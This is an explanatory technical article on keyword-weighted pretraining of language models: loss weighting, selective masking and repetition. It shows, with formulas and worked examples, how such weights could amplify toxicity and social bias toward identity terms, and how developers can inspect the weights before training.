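# Keyword-weighted pretraining and the amplification of bias and toxicity in language models

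## How a training objective can favour some words, and why that raises a concern

Keyword-weighted pretraining is a group of methods for training a language model so that chosen words count for more than the rest. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. It learns most of these probabilities during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it predicts words in a very large body of text and the training procedure corrects its errors. Every word ordinarily carries the same weight in that correction, but a developer building a model for hospitals may want drug names to carry more. Web text associates many words with insults and stereotypes, and giving a word more weight may also strengthen those associations in the model.

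### Two prediction tasks

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most chatbots are built on next-token prediction, in which a model receives the preceding tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the sentence "The patient refused insulin," if each word is one token, the model receives "The patient refused" and the right answer is *insulin*. The penalty for the prediction, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 3.9 if that probability is 0.02, 0.7 if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. The loss is calculated this way at every position in the text.

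Masked language modelling trains a model to fill in blanks. Given "The patient ____ insulin", the model has to supply *refused*, using the words on both sides of the gap. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that later work follows. It selects 15% of the positions at random and computes the loss only there. Because the placeholder that marks a blank never appears when the model is in use, it replaces the token at only 80% of the selected positions. A random token replaces the original at another 10%, and the original stays at the remaining 10%.

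Most research on favouring keywords through masking uses BERT or similar models, and masked models are still useful for some purposes. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of up to a billion parameters. They found that masked training generally gave better results on tasks such as text classification, although next-token training made more progress in the early steps. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists the masked loss among the foundations of diffusion language models, a newer type of model.

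### Three ways to favour a word

The most direct way is to multiply the loss on the chosen word. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the ordinary loss and the weighted loss are

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad\qquad L_w = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(x_t)\,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $w(x_t)$ is the keyword weight. Setting every weight to 1 turns the right-hand formula into the left-hand one. In masked language modelling the sum runs over the hidden positions only, and the model conditions on whatever remains visible.

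Suppose the model gives the four words of the example the probabilities 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. Their losses are then 1.6, 3.0, 4.6 and 3.9, and *insulin* accounts for 30% of the total. Giving *insulin* a weight of 5 raises its share to 68%. Some developers also rescale the weights so that they average 1, as in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2026). Under that rule, raising one word's weight lowers the combined weight of the others by the same amount.

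A developer of a masked model can get a similar result by hiding the chosen words more often. In *Do not Mask Randomly*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2023) hide each keyword with probability 0.75, against 0.15 for every token in their comparison run. A position with masking probability $q$ contributes on average $q$ times its loss per pass, so hiding a word five times as often has roughly the same effect as giving it a weight of 5. The match is only rough because, when a passage is full of keywords, the model loses much of the context it would have used to fill each gap. The other words are never targets in this scheme, so their weight is effectively 0. The keywords were chosen by an algorithm, whereas *Using Selective Masking as a Bridge between Pre-training and Fine-tuning* (2022) uses plain word lists.

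Repeating documents is the least selective of the methods. Every word in a document that appears five times in the training text contributes about five times as much loss. Repeating hospital notes to teach a model the word *insulin* also teaches it *patient* and *refused*, along with any opinion of the patient that the doctor wrote down. Large models already train this way, usually without a keyword list. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model whose developers gave web documents weights of 3, 5, 8 or 10 according to how many duplicates they had found, on the theory that text copied more often tends to be better.

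Weighting a word in next-token training therefore gives the model extra training in predicting that word, while repetition also gives it extra training in predicting whatever comes after the word. This difference matters a good deal when the word is the name of a social group.

### Why developers do it

Golchin and colleagues wanted models to learn specialist vocabulary, and they argue that many of the words hidden by random masking reveal little about the field a model is supposed to learn. They ran continued pretraining (further pretraining of a finished model on new text) on health claims, film reviews and pet-product reviews, with two sizes of BERT. After a final round of training on a classification task, the models trained with keyword masking were more accurate than those trained with random masking in all six combinations of text and model size, by 0.02 to 2.8 percentage points. Four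 of the six improvements were statistically significant.

Another reason to favour some words is to help the model learn rare ones. If every position is equally likely to be hidden, the model gets many chances to predict *the* but few to predict *insulin*, so it represents the rarer word poorly. *Weighted Sampling for Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) hid tokens more often when the model was predicting them badly, which in practice favours rare ones. The resulting model averaged 63.2 on tests of sentence similarity, compared with 57.7 for a BERT model given the same additional training with random masking.

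Li, Larson and Leach used keyword weighting to try to stop models from reciting their training text. They gave more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere, and less to the small common words that fix a sentence's exact wording. To test this, they planted 100 passages, ten copies of each, among 20,000 other sequences. They then prompted each model with the opening of a passage and measured the longest run of tokens it reproduced exactly. Across five models, with a light form of training that leaves the original parameters frozen, the average run became 14% shorter. In the one small model whose parameters they trained in full, it became 58% shorter.

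Developers usually repeat specialist text because it is scarce. Good text in a specialist field grows more slowly than training budgets, so its share of the mixture shrinks. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to seven repetitions of code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. Results were best at around five repetitions for mathematics and at fewer for the other fields. Beyond that, the models began to overfit, or fit the noise in the repeated text. *Jais 2* (2026) raised the share of chosen fields late in the training of its Arabic-centred models and found the largest gains in those fields.

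So the methods do what developers want, though the improvement is often modest. None of these measurements covers what else the models learned.

### Toxicity, social bias and amplification

Toxicity means insulting, hateful or threatening language. Definitions vary in breadth. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, reserve the word for offensive language that attacks a social group or incites hatred or violence against it. The automatic classifiers that researchers use to score toxicity, usually from 0 to 1, tend to cast a wider net. Discourse, a maker of forum software, describes the standard model of Google's Perspective scorer as one that flags rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion. A curse between friends can count under the second definition and not under the first. (Perspective has been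 a common yardstick in this research, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* the service ends on 31 December 2026.)

Social bias is a systematic difference in what a model says about different social groups, or in how well it serves them. Gallegos and colleagues add that such differences arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries", which separates social bias from the many harmless skews in any body of text. One of their examples compares the probabilities a model gives to the next word after "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". Social bias differs from toxicity, because a model can stereotype a group in polite language or be equally foul about everyone. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists stereotyping and demeaning as separate harms.

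Amplification needs a baseline. Here it means more toxicity or bias than the same model shows after training on the same data with equal weights:

$$A = B(\text{model with keyword weights}) - B(\text{model with equal weights})$$

where $B$ is any score of toxicity or bias. Suppose that a group's name precedes an insult in 4% of its appearances in the training text. A model with equal weights continues the name with an insult 5% of the time, and a model with keyword weights does so 9% of the time. The models inherited 4 points from the text and ordinary training added 1. The keyword weights account for the other 4, so $A$ is 4 percentage points.

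Many researchers compare a model with its training data instead. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), an early and much-cited paper on image recognition, describes a data set in which women make up 66% of the people shown cooking, and a trained model that predicts 84%. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automatic scoring of English learners' work, makes the same kind of comparison by subtracting the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. This baseline is misleading for judging keyword weights, because ordinary training may already exaggerate biases in the data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that it typically does, citing a string of studies in which the biases in model output exceed those in the training data. In the example above, a comparison with the training text would attribute 5 points to the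 keyword weights when they caused 4.

A third usage of "amplification" is further from the one adopted here. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, examined a masked model trained on hospital notes. The word *refused* appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in the notes on Black patients and 7.8 times in those on White patients. Yet in otherwise identical sentences, the model gave *refused* a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan counts any such reversal as amplification, and finds one in 21 of 32 statistically significant results. Because these associations were reversed rather than strengthened, they provide little evidence about amplification in the sense used here. They do suggest that a model's associations can't be reliably inferred from word counts in its training text alone.

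### Two cases of concern

In the first case, the favoured word is itself abusive. This can happen unintentionally. A rule that favours words frequent in one text and rare elsewhere, like the one Li and colleagues used against memorization, would give a high weight to a slur that someone repeats throughout a rant. A developer might also favour slurs deliberately, to build a model that detects them.

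The concern is worth taking seriously even if abusive text is a small part of the training data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found toxic material in the web text that models train on, and suggested that this material likely enables models to produce toxic language unprompted. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in a small training corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the measured bias significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much, but did not reduce bias equally. The experiment only tested removing toxic text, so the idea that favouring toxic words would increase bias is an inference, though a natural one.

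The second case is harder to spot. The favoured word is neutral but often occurs in abusive text. The most likely examples are identity terms, which are words for a religion, nationality, gender or other social group. A developer might put a weight on *Muslim* so that the model learns more about Islam, but what it learns depends on the text in which the word appears. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT models of four sizes on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web. The web text was more negative about the identity groups they measured, and the larger models learned this negativity.

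Something similar has happened at a later stage of training. Reward models score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it towards the better ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranked single words by the score they received as the "greatest thing ever", and words for minority groups scored low. The paper's likely explanation is that these words appear disproportionately often in the examples that human raters rejected. This case didn't involve keyword weights, but it shows how a neutral word can take on the tone of the text it appears in.

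A reasonable objection to the second case is that a weight on *Muslim* applies equally to every occurrence of the word, friendly or hostile, so the mix of contexts doesn't change. In next-token training, the weight acts directly on the probability of the word itself, including its probability after hostile text. It can change what the model writes *after* the word only through the parameters that all predictions share, and a proof in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) leaves the direction of such indirect effects open. Equal weights don't guarantee fairness either. Gallegos and colleagues list equal treatment of all training examples among the choices that can affect a model's bias, so a well-chosen weight might even reduce bias.

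No published experiment appears to vary keyword weights and then measure toxicity or social bias. Golchin and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that keyword extraction "may amplify bias" and leave the question to further work. Li, Larson and Leach tested memorization, summaries and question answering instead. In the broadest comparison of masked models, *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) looked for the causes of social bias across 39 models. The factors they considered include training objective, model size, data and tokenization, but not keyword weights.

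## Choosing the words and setting their weights

Most developers set keyword weights with a rule, which assigns weights to thousands of words that nobody checks individually. Some rules use a word list, and others use word counts or the model's errors. Any of them can raise the weight of a slur or an identity term without the developer noticing. None of the papers that introduced the main rules reports a test for toxicity or social bias, although two present their rules as a way to reduce "bias", meaning a model's poor performance on rare or difficult words.

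### Word lists

The most transparent rule is a table that gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight. In *POTracker*, Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues (2026) tried one while fine-tuning a chatbot (training it further on examples of a single task) to rewrite reports of power cuts in a standard format. The format labels each item of data with a tag in angle brackets. Their table gave extra weight to tokens that form tags, such as the brackets, and gave all ordinary words the same, lower weight.

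The weights brought no visible benefit. The model scored 15.93% on a combined measure of wording and tag structure, while the same model without fine-tuning scored 16.20%. Phan and colleagues instead recommend a loss that adds a penalty when the whole report differs from the correct one, and the model fine-tuned with that loss scored 69.14%. The comparison includes no model fine-tuned with equal weights, so it doesn't isolate the table's effect.

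A slur can enter such a table only if someone lists it or a token that forms part of it. Identity terms can enter more easily, because a fixed weight applies wherever the token occurs. A clothing retailer that puts a weight on *black* also puts it on every mention of black people in the training text. Another method in the same paper avoids this by locating the tags in each document and weighting only the tokens inside them, so the weight is attached to a place in the text instead of a word. This method scored no better (16.13%).

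Golchin and colleagues built their list with KeyBERT, a program that represents a document and each of its words as vectors and picks the words whose vectors are closest in direction to the document's. They took up to ten words from each document, counted how often each word came up across the collection, and dropped those below a cut-off. For the health claims, a cut-off of eight kept *health* and *coronavirus* and removed *gym* and *gift*.

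The finished lists contained 2,116 words for the health claims, 7,274 for the film reviews and 6,881 for the pet-product reviews. Two authors rated samples of 50 masked words from each collection and counted 11 to 14 irrelevant words per sample. They rated only relevance, so the ratings don't show how many of the words were insults or named a social group.

Identity terms can easily make such a list, because documents are often about social groups. The 7,274 keywords from film reviews very likely include some. Slurs are less likely to make the list, since a word has to sum up several documents to survive the cut-off, but a collection with a lot of abuse could supply some. Every word on the list has the same chance of being masked, whether it is *coronavirus* or the name of a religion. The ethics statement notes that KeyBERT "has not been reported" to amplify bias, but an absence of reports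 is weaker evidence than a test would be.

### Weights from word counts

A developer can also skip the list and let word counts decide. Zhang and colleagues proposed two masking rules under the name WSBERT, and the simpler one uses only the number of times a token $v$ occurs in the training text:

$$\text{weight}(v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(\text{count}(v),\ 10)}}$$

The chance of hiding a token is proportional to its weight relative to the other tokens in the sentence. A token with a million occurrences has a weight of 0.001, and one with 10,000 has a weight of 0.01. The weight is capped at 0.316, for tokens with ten occurrences or fewer, because extremely rare tokens are usually noise.

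This rule automatically gives slurs a high weight in any text where they are rare, which presumably includes the Wikipedia text that Zhang and colleagues used. It also gives the names of social groups unequal weights. The name of a small ethnic group with 100 mentions gets a weight of 0.1, about 32 times that of a nationality with 100,000 mentions. The higher weight could be useful because it trains the model more on a word it would otherwise barely learn, but it could be harmful if most of the 100 mentions are hostile. The count-based rule averaged 59.2 on the sentence-similarity tests, only modestly better than random masking. The larger gain described earlier came from the second WSBERT rule, which uses the model's errors.

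Li and colleagues used a more elaborate count called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Search engines have long used it to find the words that characterize a document. It multiplies the number of times a token occurs in the passage at hand by a factor that is larger for tokens found in few other passages. The raw weight of token $v$ in a given passage is

$$w'(v) = \text{tf}(v)\left[\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}(v)} + 1\right]$$

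where $\text{tf}(v)$ is the count in that passage, $N$ is the number of passages in the comparison set and $\text{df}(v)$ is the number of those that contain the token. Counting across an entire training corpus would be expensive, so the comparison set is a rolling buffer of recent text. In the memorization experiment it held 16 batches of 8 passages, which makes $N = 128$, with 256 tokens in each passage. The program then divides every raw weight by the average in the current batch.

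The table gives some examples. The last column assumes a batch average of 5, which is plausible for ordinary prose but will vary.

| Token | Uses in this passage | Passages containing it (of 128) | Raw weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1 | 1 | 5.17 | 1.03 |
| Same rare word | 3 | 1 | 15.5 | 3.10 |
| *the* | 10 | 128 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Name of a social group | 1 | 3 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
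| Same name | 6 | 3 | 26.8 | 5.37 |

The weight in the first row is $\ln(129/2) + 1 = 5.17$. For *the*, the logarithm is zero because every passage contains the word, so the weight of 10 comes entirely from its ten uses. In this example, *the* gets nearly twice the weight of a rare word that occurs once, which is a little at odds with the rule's stated purpose of shifting training away from common words.

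Repetition can raise a weight more than rarity can. With a buffer of 128 passages, rarity multiplies a weight by at most 5.17, while a word's count in a passage can go much higher. Each of the three uses in the second row also has the tripled weight, so together they contribute nine times the weight of a single use. The rule therefore strongly favours a slur repeated in a rant, though the effect would be weaker if many passages in the buffer were abusive. If 20 of the 128 passages contained the slur, a single use would have a raw weight of 2.8.

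The last two rows show that TF-IDF gives *Muslim* more weight in passages that repeat it, which counters the objection that the weight applies equally to friendly and hostile text. A passing mention of the group gets slightly less weight than in ordinary training, while each mention in a passage that repeats the name often gets more than five times as much. If hostile posts repeat a group's name more than ordinary text does, the rule tilts the training towards hostile posts. An encyclopedia article on Islam also repeats the word, so the direction of the tilt depends on the corpus.

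Li and colleagues reported that TF-IDF weights reduced memorization most where the model otherwise memorized most. When they trained all the parameters of a small model with equal token weights, it reproduced up to 128 tokens of a planted passage exactly, and TF-IDF weights cut that maximum to 18. When they froze the same model's original parameters, it memorized little under either loss, and the TF-IDF weights made no measurable difference.

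Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on unseen text, improved in five of six configurations. Summary scores changed by at most half a point. The share of questions answered exactly right fell in all six configurations, by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, which the paper treats as negligible. All the experiments started from pretrained models. The paper warns that low weights on function words could slow the learning of grammar when a model is trained from scratch.

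The memorization result offers little reassurance about toxicity. A model may stop reproducing an abusive post word for word and still learn the post's most distinctive word better than before, because the rule is meant to give more weight to distinctive words.

### Weights from the model's own errors

The remaining rules give more weight wherever prediction is difficult for the model, regardless of the words involved, so the weights change as the model learns.

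The second WSBERT rule keeps one weight per token in memory and updates it after every batch to $\exp(\text{loss}/0.2)$. The weight rises steeply with loss, so a token with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 148 and a token with a loss of 2 gets about 22,000. Compared with random masking, the rule raised the average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 82.3 to 83.2. Accuracy on the GLUE sentiment test fell from 92.8 to 91.4, and training took 20 hours instead of 11.

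Slurs get a high weight under this rule if the model predicts them badly, which is likely for rare words. Identity terms may also get a high weight, even when the model is well trained. Many nationalities would fit the gap in "The ____ man moved to the city", so the model gives each a modest probability. The loss therefore stays high, and the rule keeps hiding those words.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, addressed this problem of several valid answers in next-token training. An earlier method called focal loss gives more weight to a position when the correct token has a low probability. Their example is "I like playing basketball". A model may reasonably give *basketball* a probability of only 0.18, because *football* and *golf* would also do, and focal loss would count it as difficult. Their own rule looks at the whole range of predictions instead:

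$$w_t = (1 + H_t)^{\gamma}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\ln p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the weighting. With $\gamma = 1$, a position gets a weight of 1 if the model gives one token all the probability and 2.4 if it splits the probability equally among four tokens. The maximum weight for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is 11.4.

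The rule only partly solves the problem, because a choice among eight equally likely nationalities would still get a weight of 3.1. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) make the general criticism in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that weighting by uncertainty can favour tokens that are merely ambiguous. Identity terms are often ambiguous in this way.

The weight at each position depends on how unsure the model is, not on which token follows. A slur that appears unexpectedly therefore gets a high weight, while one that follows a long tirade may get a weight close to 1 because the model already expects it. A table of vocabulary weights would not show either case.

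In models of 6.7 billion parameters, Su and colleagues raised the average score on common-sense tests with five worked examples in the prompt from 58.7 to 59.7, and accuracy on trivia questions without examples from 17.1% to 20.6%. The social sciences score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 29.6 to 28.1. Su and colleagues also warn that noisy text tends to produce high entropy, so the rule may give it far too much weight. Abusive posts full of odd spellings could well count as noisy text.

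Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, tried to separate difficult tokens worth learning from noise. In an ordinary training run on mathematical web pages, they found that only 26% of tokens showed a clear fall in loss. The model already predicted about half of them well, and 11% remained difficult throughout. Their rule works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen body of text.
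2. For each token in the main training text, subtract the reference model's loss from the current model's loss. The difference is the excess loss.
3. Rank the tokens in the batch by excess loss. Compute the training loss on the top 60% (70% for the larger model) and give the rest a weight of zero.

The model still uses the zero-weight tokens as context. A 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% across nine mathematics tests with this selection, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. A version for general text gained an average of 6.8 points across 15 tests.

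Whether the rule raises a slur's weight depends mostly on the reference model. If the current model gives a slur a probability of 0.02 and a reference model trained on polite text gives it 0.005, the losses are 3.9 and 5.3. The excess loss is −1.4, so the rule probably won't select the slur. But if the polite text contains a stereotype about some group, the reference model might give the group's name a probability of 0.2 in that context, for a loss of 1.6. If the current model gives the name 0.02, the excess loss is 2.3, and the rule will probably select it. The rule can therefore filter out crude abuse and still select words that express a stereotype politely. If both models have learned the stereotype equally well, the excess loss is near zero, and selection depends on what else is in the batch.

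Lin and colleagues noticed that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during training on mathematics. They write that "no adverse effects, like biases, have been observed" from this, but they describe no test that could have detected any. They also suggest training the reference model to emphasize harmlessness, which fits the first of the two cases above, but they do not try this in the paper.

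### Words made of several tokens

These rules mostly assign weights to tokens, and a rare word is often several tokens. Helm and colleagues give an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades reappears after about 10,000 tokens. Their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits his name into *Mel*, *qu*, *í* and *ades*. Their rule compares a model that can look far back in the text with one that can't, and gives more weight to tokens on which their losses differ. It raised the weight of *Mel* and lowered that of *ades*, which both models can guess from the earlier parts of the name.

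The loss on a word is the sum of the losses on its pieces. If piece $k$ has loss $\ell_k$ and weight $w_k$, the weight on the word as a whole is

$$w_{\text{word}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_k \ell_k}$$

In the example, *Mel*, the first piece, had a loss of 3.76, and no other piece had a loss above 0.02. The weighted loss therefore depends almost entirely on the weight of the first piece.

Under TF-IDF, splitting a rare word into several tokens usually dilutes its weight, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A slur that occurs once in the buffer has a raw weight of 5.17 as a single token. If the tokenizer splits it in two, and the first piece occurs in 40 of the 128 passages and the second in 90, their raw weights are 2.15 and 1.35. If the losses on the two pieces are 4.0 and 0.2, the loss-weighted average for the whole word is 2.11, less than half its unsplit weight.

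Splitting can also raise the weight. If the first piece occurs five more times in the same passage as part of other words, its count is 6 and its raw weight rises to 12.9. The extra weight then applies to those other words too. A fixed vocabulary table has the same side effect, since a weight on one piece of a slur also applies to every harmless word that contains the piece.

Tokenizers generally keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so the name of a large nationality may be one token while the name of a small minority is three. The two names can then end up with different weights even if the text discusses both groups in the same way. Plurals, capital letters and deliberate misspellings can also change the split. Golchin and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their program matches whole words from the list and then hides the tokens that make them up.

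### Inspecting the weights before training

A developer can find most of these problems by computing the weights of sensitive words before training starts. The developer first lists slurs and identity terms, including plurals and common misspellings, and runs each through the tokenizer to see its pieces. If the weights come from a fixed table or a keyword list, the developer can then look up the weight of each piece.

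When the weighting rule is based on counts, a developer can check the weights by running the weighting code over the training text without a model, which takes little compute. Even during training, TF-IDF weighting added less than 3% to the time per step. For each sensitive word, the developer should record the average weight per occurrence and compare it with the weights of other groups' names and of ordinary words that are about as frequent. Li and colleagues leave the study of how weights are distributed across pieces of words to future work, so the published results don't show what is normal.

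A name's average weight can obscure the most important pattern, so it helps to total the weights separately for hostile passages, which a toxicity classifier can identify. Suppose a group's name occurs 1,000 times. In 900 cases it is the only mention in an ordinary passage, and the other 100 occurrences are in hostile passages that each repeat it about six times. With the final weights from the table, the ordinary mentions contribute 900 × 0.89 = 801 and the hostile ones 100 × 5.37 = 537. Hostile passages therefore contain only 10% of the mentions but receive 40% of the weight. The name's average weight is just 1.34, so a developer who checked only the average would probably not notice. Estimating the effect on the model's predictions takes a separate calculation, but a developer who sees the imbalance can cap or remove the weight before training.

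Checking rules that depend on the model's errors requires a model, so the developer can run the starting model over a sample of the text and record the weight at each position where a sensitive word occurs. For the method of Lin and colleagues, the developer can record the share of those positions that the rule selects, again separately for hostile and ordinary passages. Because the weights change as the model learns, the program should keep logging them throughout the run.

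## Working out what a weight does to the model's predictions

If a model fits its weighted training loss perfectly, a fixed weight on a word multiplies the word's odds by the same factor in every context. Odds here are the probability that the word comes next divided by the probability that it doesn't. A developer can therefore estimate a weight's effect with simple arithmetic before training, although real models depart from the estimate in several ways.

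### The best prediction under a weighted loss

Take one context $c$, such as "The patient refused", and suppose it occurs many times in the training text. Let $p(v \mid c)$ be the share of those occurrences in which word $v$ comes next, and $q(v \mid c)$ the probability that the model gives to $v$. For simplicity, each word is one token. The average weighted loss in this context is

$$-\sum_v w(v)\,p(v \mid c)\,\ln q(v \mid c)$$

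The products $w(v)p(v \mid c)$ don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z = \sum_u w(u)p(u \mid c)$ gives a proper set of probabilities, $r(v \mid c)$. The loss is then $Z$ times $-\sum r \ln q$, and that sum splits in two:

$$-\sum_v r \ln q = -\sum_v r \ln r + \sum_v r \ln \frac{r}{q}$$

The model has no influence on the first part or on $Z$. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $r$ and positive otherwise. So the loss is smallest when

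$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{w(v)\,p(v \mid c)}{\sum_u w(u)\,p(u \mid c)}$$

Dividing this expression for $v$ by the same expression for a rival word $u$ removes the sum:

$$\frac{q(v \mid c)}{q(u \mid c)} = \frac{w(v)}{w(u)} \cdot \frac{p(v \mid c)}{p(u \mid c)}$$

If every other word has a weight of 1, the odds of $v$ are multiplied by $w(v)$ in every context. This adds $\ln w(v)$ to the word's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. A weight of 5, for example, adds 1.61. Only the ratios between weights matter, so rescaling them to average 1 does not change this effect.

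Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, prove the same formula for weights that come from a frozen copy of the model. The proof also holds for a keyword table, because it only requires the weights to stay fixed during training.

The formula also follows from the individual training steps. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* shows that each example pushes the correct word's logit up and the other words' logits down, in proportion to the correct word's weight. Averaged over all occurrences of the context, the push on the logit of $v$ is $w(v)p(v \mid c) - q(v \mid c)Z$. If the model has already learned a word's true probability of 0.02 and the developer then gives the word a weight of 5, the push is 0.1 − 0.02 × 1.08 = 0.078, so the word's probability starts to rise. The push reaches zero exactly when $q$ satisfies the formula.

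The entropy rule of Su and colleagues updates the weights during training, but it gives every candidate word in a context the same weight. That weight cancels out of the formula as long as the training program treats it as a constant at each step. A rule like this shifts training effort between contexts but doesn't favour a slur over the other candidate words.

Weights based on the probability the model gives the correct word do change the target. Hu and colleagues analyse a method that gives more weight to words the model already predicts well, and show that in the idealized limit all the probability goes to the most common next word. Giving more weight to badly predicted words shifts probability towards rarer words. With a weight of $1/q$, for instance, training reaches equilibrium only when the model's probability $q$ for each word is proportional to the square root of $p$, the word's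 probability in the text. A slur that is 25 times less likely than another word in the text would then be only five times less likely in the model's predictions.

### Selective masking

Selective masking leads to the same formula for predictions at the blanks. Suppose the program hides each occurrence of word $v$ with probability $m(v)$, independently of the other positions. Among all the blanks with the same visible words around them, the share that conceal $v$ is proportional to $m(v)p(v \mid c)$. A model trained with equal loss on those blanks therefore learns

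$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{m(v)\,p(v \mid c)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u \mid c)}$$

How much this changes the predictions depends on how widely the masking rates vary. *Typhoon* (2023), which tunes masking rates to a task, reports a BERT run with rates from 0.221 for the least-masked token to 0.369 for the most-masked. Those rates would change the odds between any two words by a factor of at most 1.67. The count-based rule of Zhang and colleagues has a much wider range. Under that rule, if a small ethnic group's name is 1,000 times rarer than a large nationality's, the model would learn to treat it as only about 32 times rarer.

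Golchin and colleagues hid only keywords, so the formula, taken literally, implies that their models would eventually fill every blank with a keyword and give no probability to anything else. A short period of continued pretraining won't have so extreme an effect. The distortion also matters less if developers then turn the model into a classifier, as Golchin and colleagues did, because the classifier doesn't fill in blanks.

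### A weight of 5 on a hostile word

Suppose a hostile word has a probability of 0.02 after one group's name and 0.002 after another's. With a weight of 5, the formula gives

$$\frac{5 \times 0.02}{5 \times 0.02 + 0.98} = 0.093 \qquad\qquad \frac{5 \times 0.002}{5 \times 0.002 + 0.998} = 0.0099$$

The gap between the groups grows from 0.018 to 0.083. The table shows the same calculation for other weights.

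| Weight | After first name | After second name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.091 | 0.414 |
| 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.286 |

The weight multiplies both odds equally, so the odds ratio (the odds after the first name divided by the odds after the second) stays at about 10.2 in every row. The gap between the two probabilities grows until the weight reaches about 156, then shrinks as the hostile word becomes likely after both names.

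So whether the weight has amplified bias depends on which score is used. A weight of 5 produces an amplification $A$ of 6.5 percentage points if the score $B$ is the gap, and zero if it is the odds ratio. The gap is closer to what readers experience. In 1,000 continuations about each group, the difference grows from 18 hostile words to 83. The odds ratio better shows whether the model associates the word with one group more strongly than the text does. But a developer who reports only the odds ratio could truthfully claim no amplification even if the model insults the first group more than four times as often as before.

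Small probabilities also add up over a long answer. If a slur has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each position, and the positions are independent, it appears at least once in 2% of 200-token answers. A weight of 5 raises that to 9.5%. The true figure could be higher, because a slur at the start of an answer makes further hostile text more likely.

If the model uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, a weight can have no effect on the output until it passes a threshold. Suppose that in some context a hostile word has a probability of 0.20 and a harmless word, the most probable, has 0.50. Greedy decoding never produces the hostile word there. At a weight of 5, the hostile word's probability rises to 0.56 and the harmless word's falls to 0.28, so greedy decoding produces the hostile word every time. The threshold is a weight of 2.5, the ratio of the two original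 probabilities. A test with greedy decoding would therefore show no change in the chosen word at a weight of 2, but would show the hostile word every time at a weight of 3.

### The favoured word, the text after it and whole documents

In next-token training, a weight on *Muslim* applies to the prediction of that word itself. The code that Phan and colleagues publish for their weight table works this way, using the correct next token at each position to look up the weight.

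Suppose the training text contains 100 hostile openings, after which *Muslim* comes next with probability 0.10, and 10,000 ordinary ones, after which the probability is 0.005. A weight of 5 raises these probabilities to 0.357 and 0.0245. If the model continues each opening once, it writes the word about 281 times instead of 60. Mentions after hostile openings rise from 10 to 36, but their share of all mentions falls from 17% to 13%, because the weight raises a higher probability by a smaller factor.

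The words that follow *Muslim* still have a weight of 1, so the model's best prediction for them doesn't change. If an insult follows the name 4% of the time in the text, the model's best prediction is also 4%. The total number of insults rises from 2.4 to about 11 only because there are more mentions of the name. Giving the insults themselves a weight of 5 would be much worse, because it would raise the 4% to 17%.

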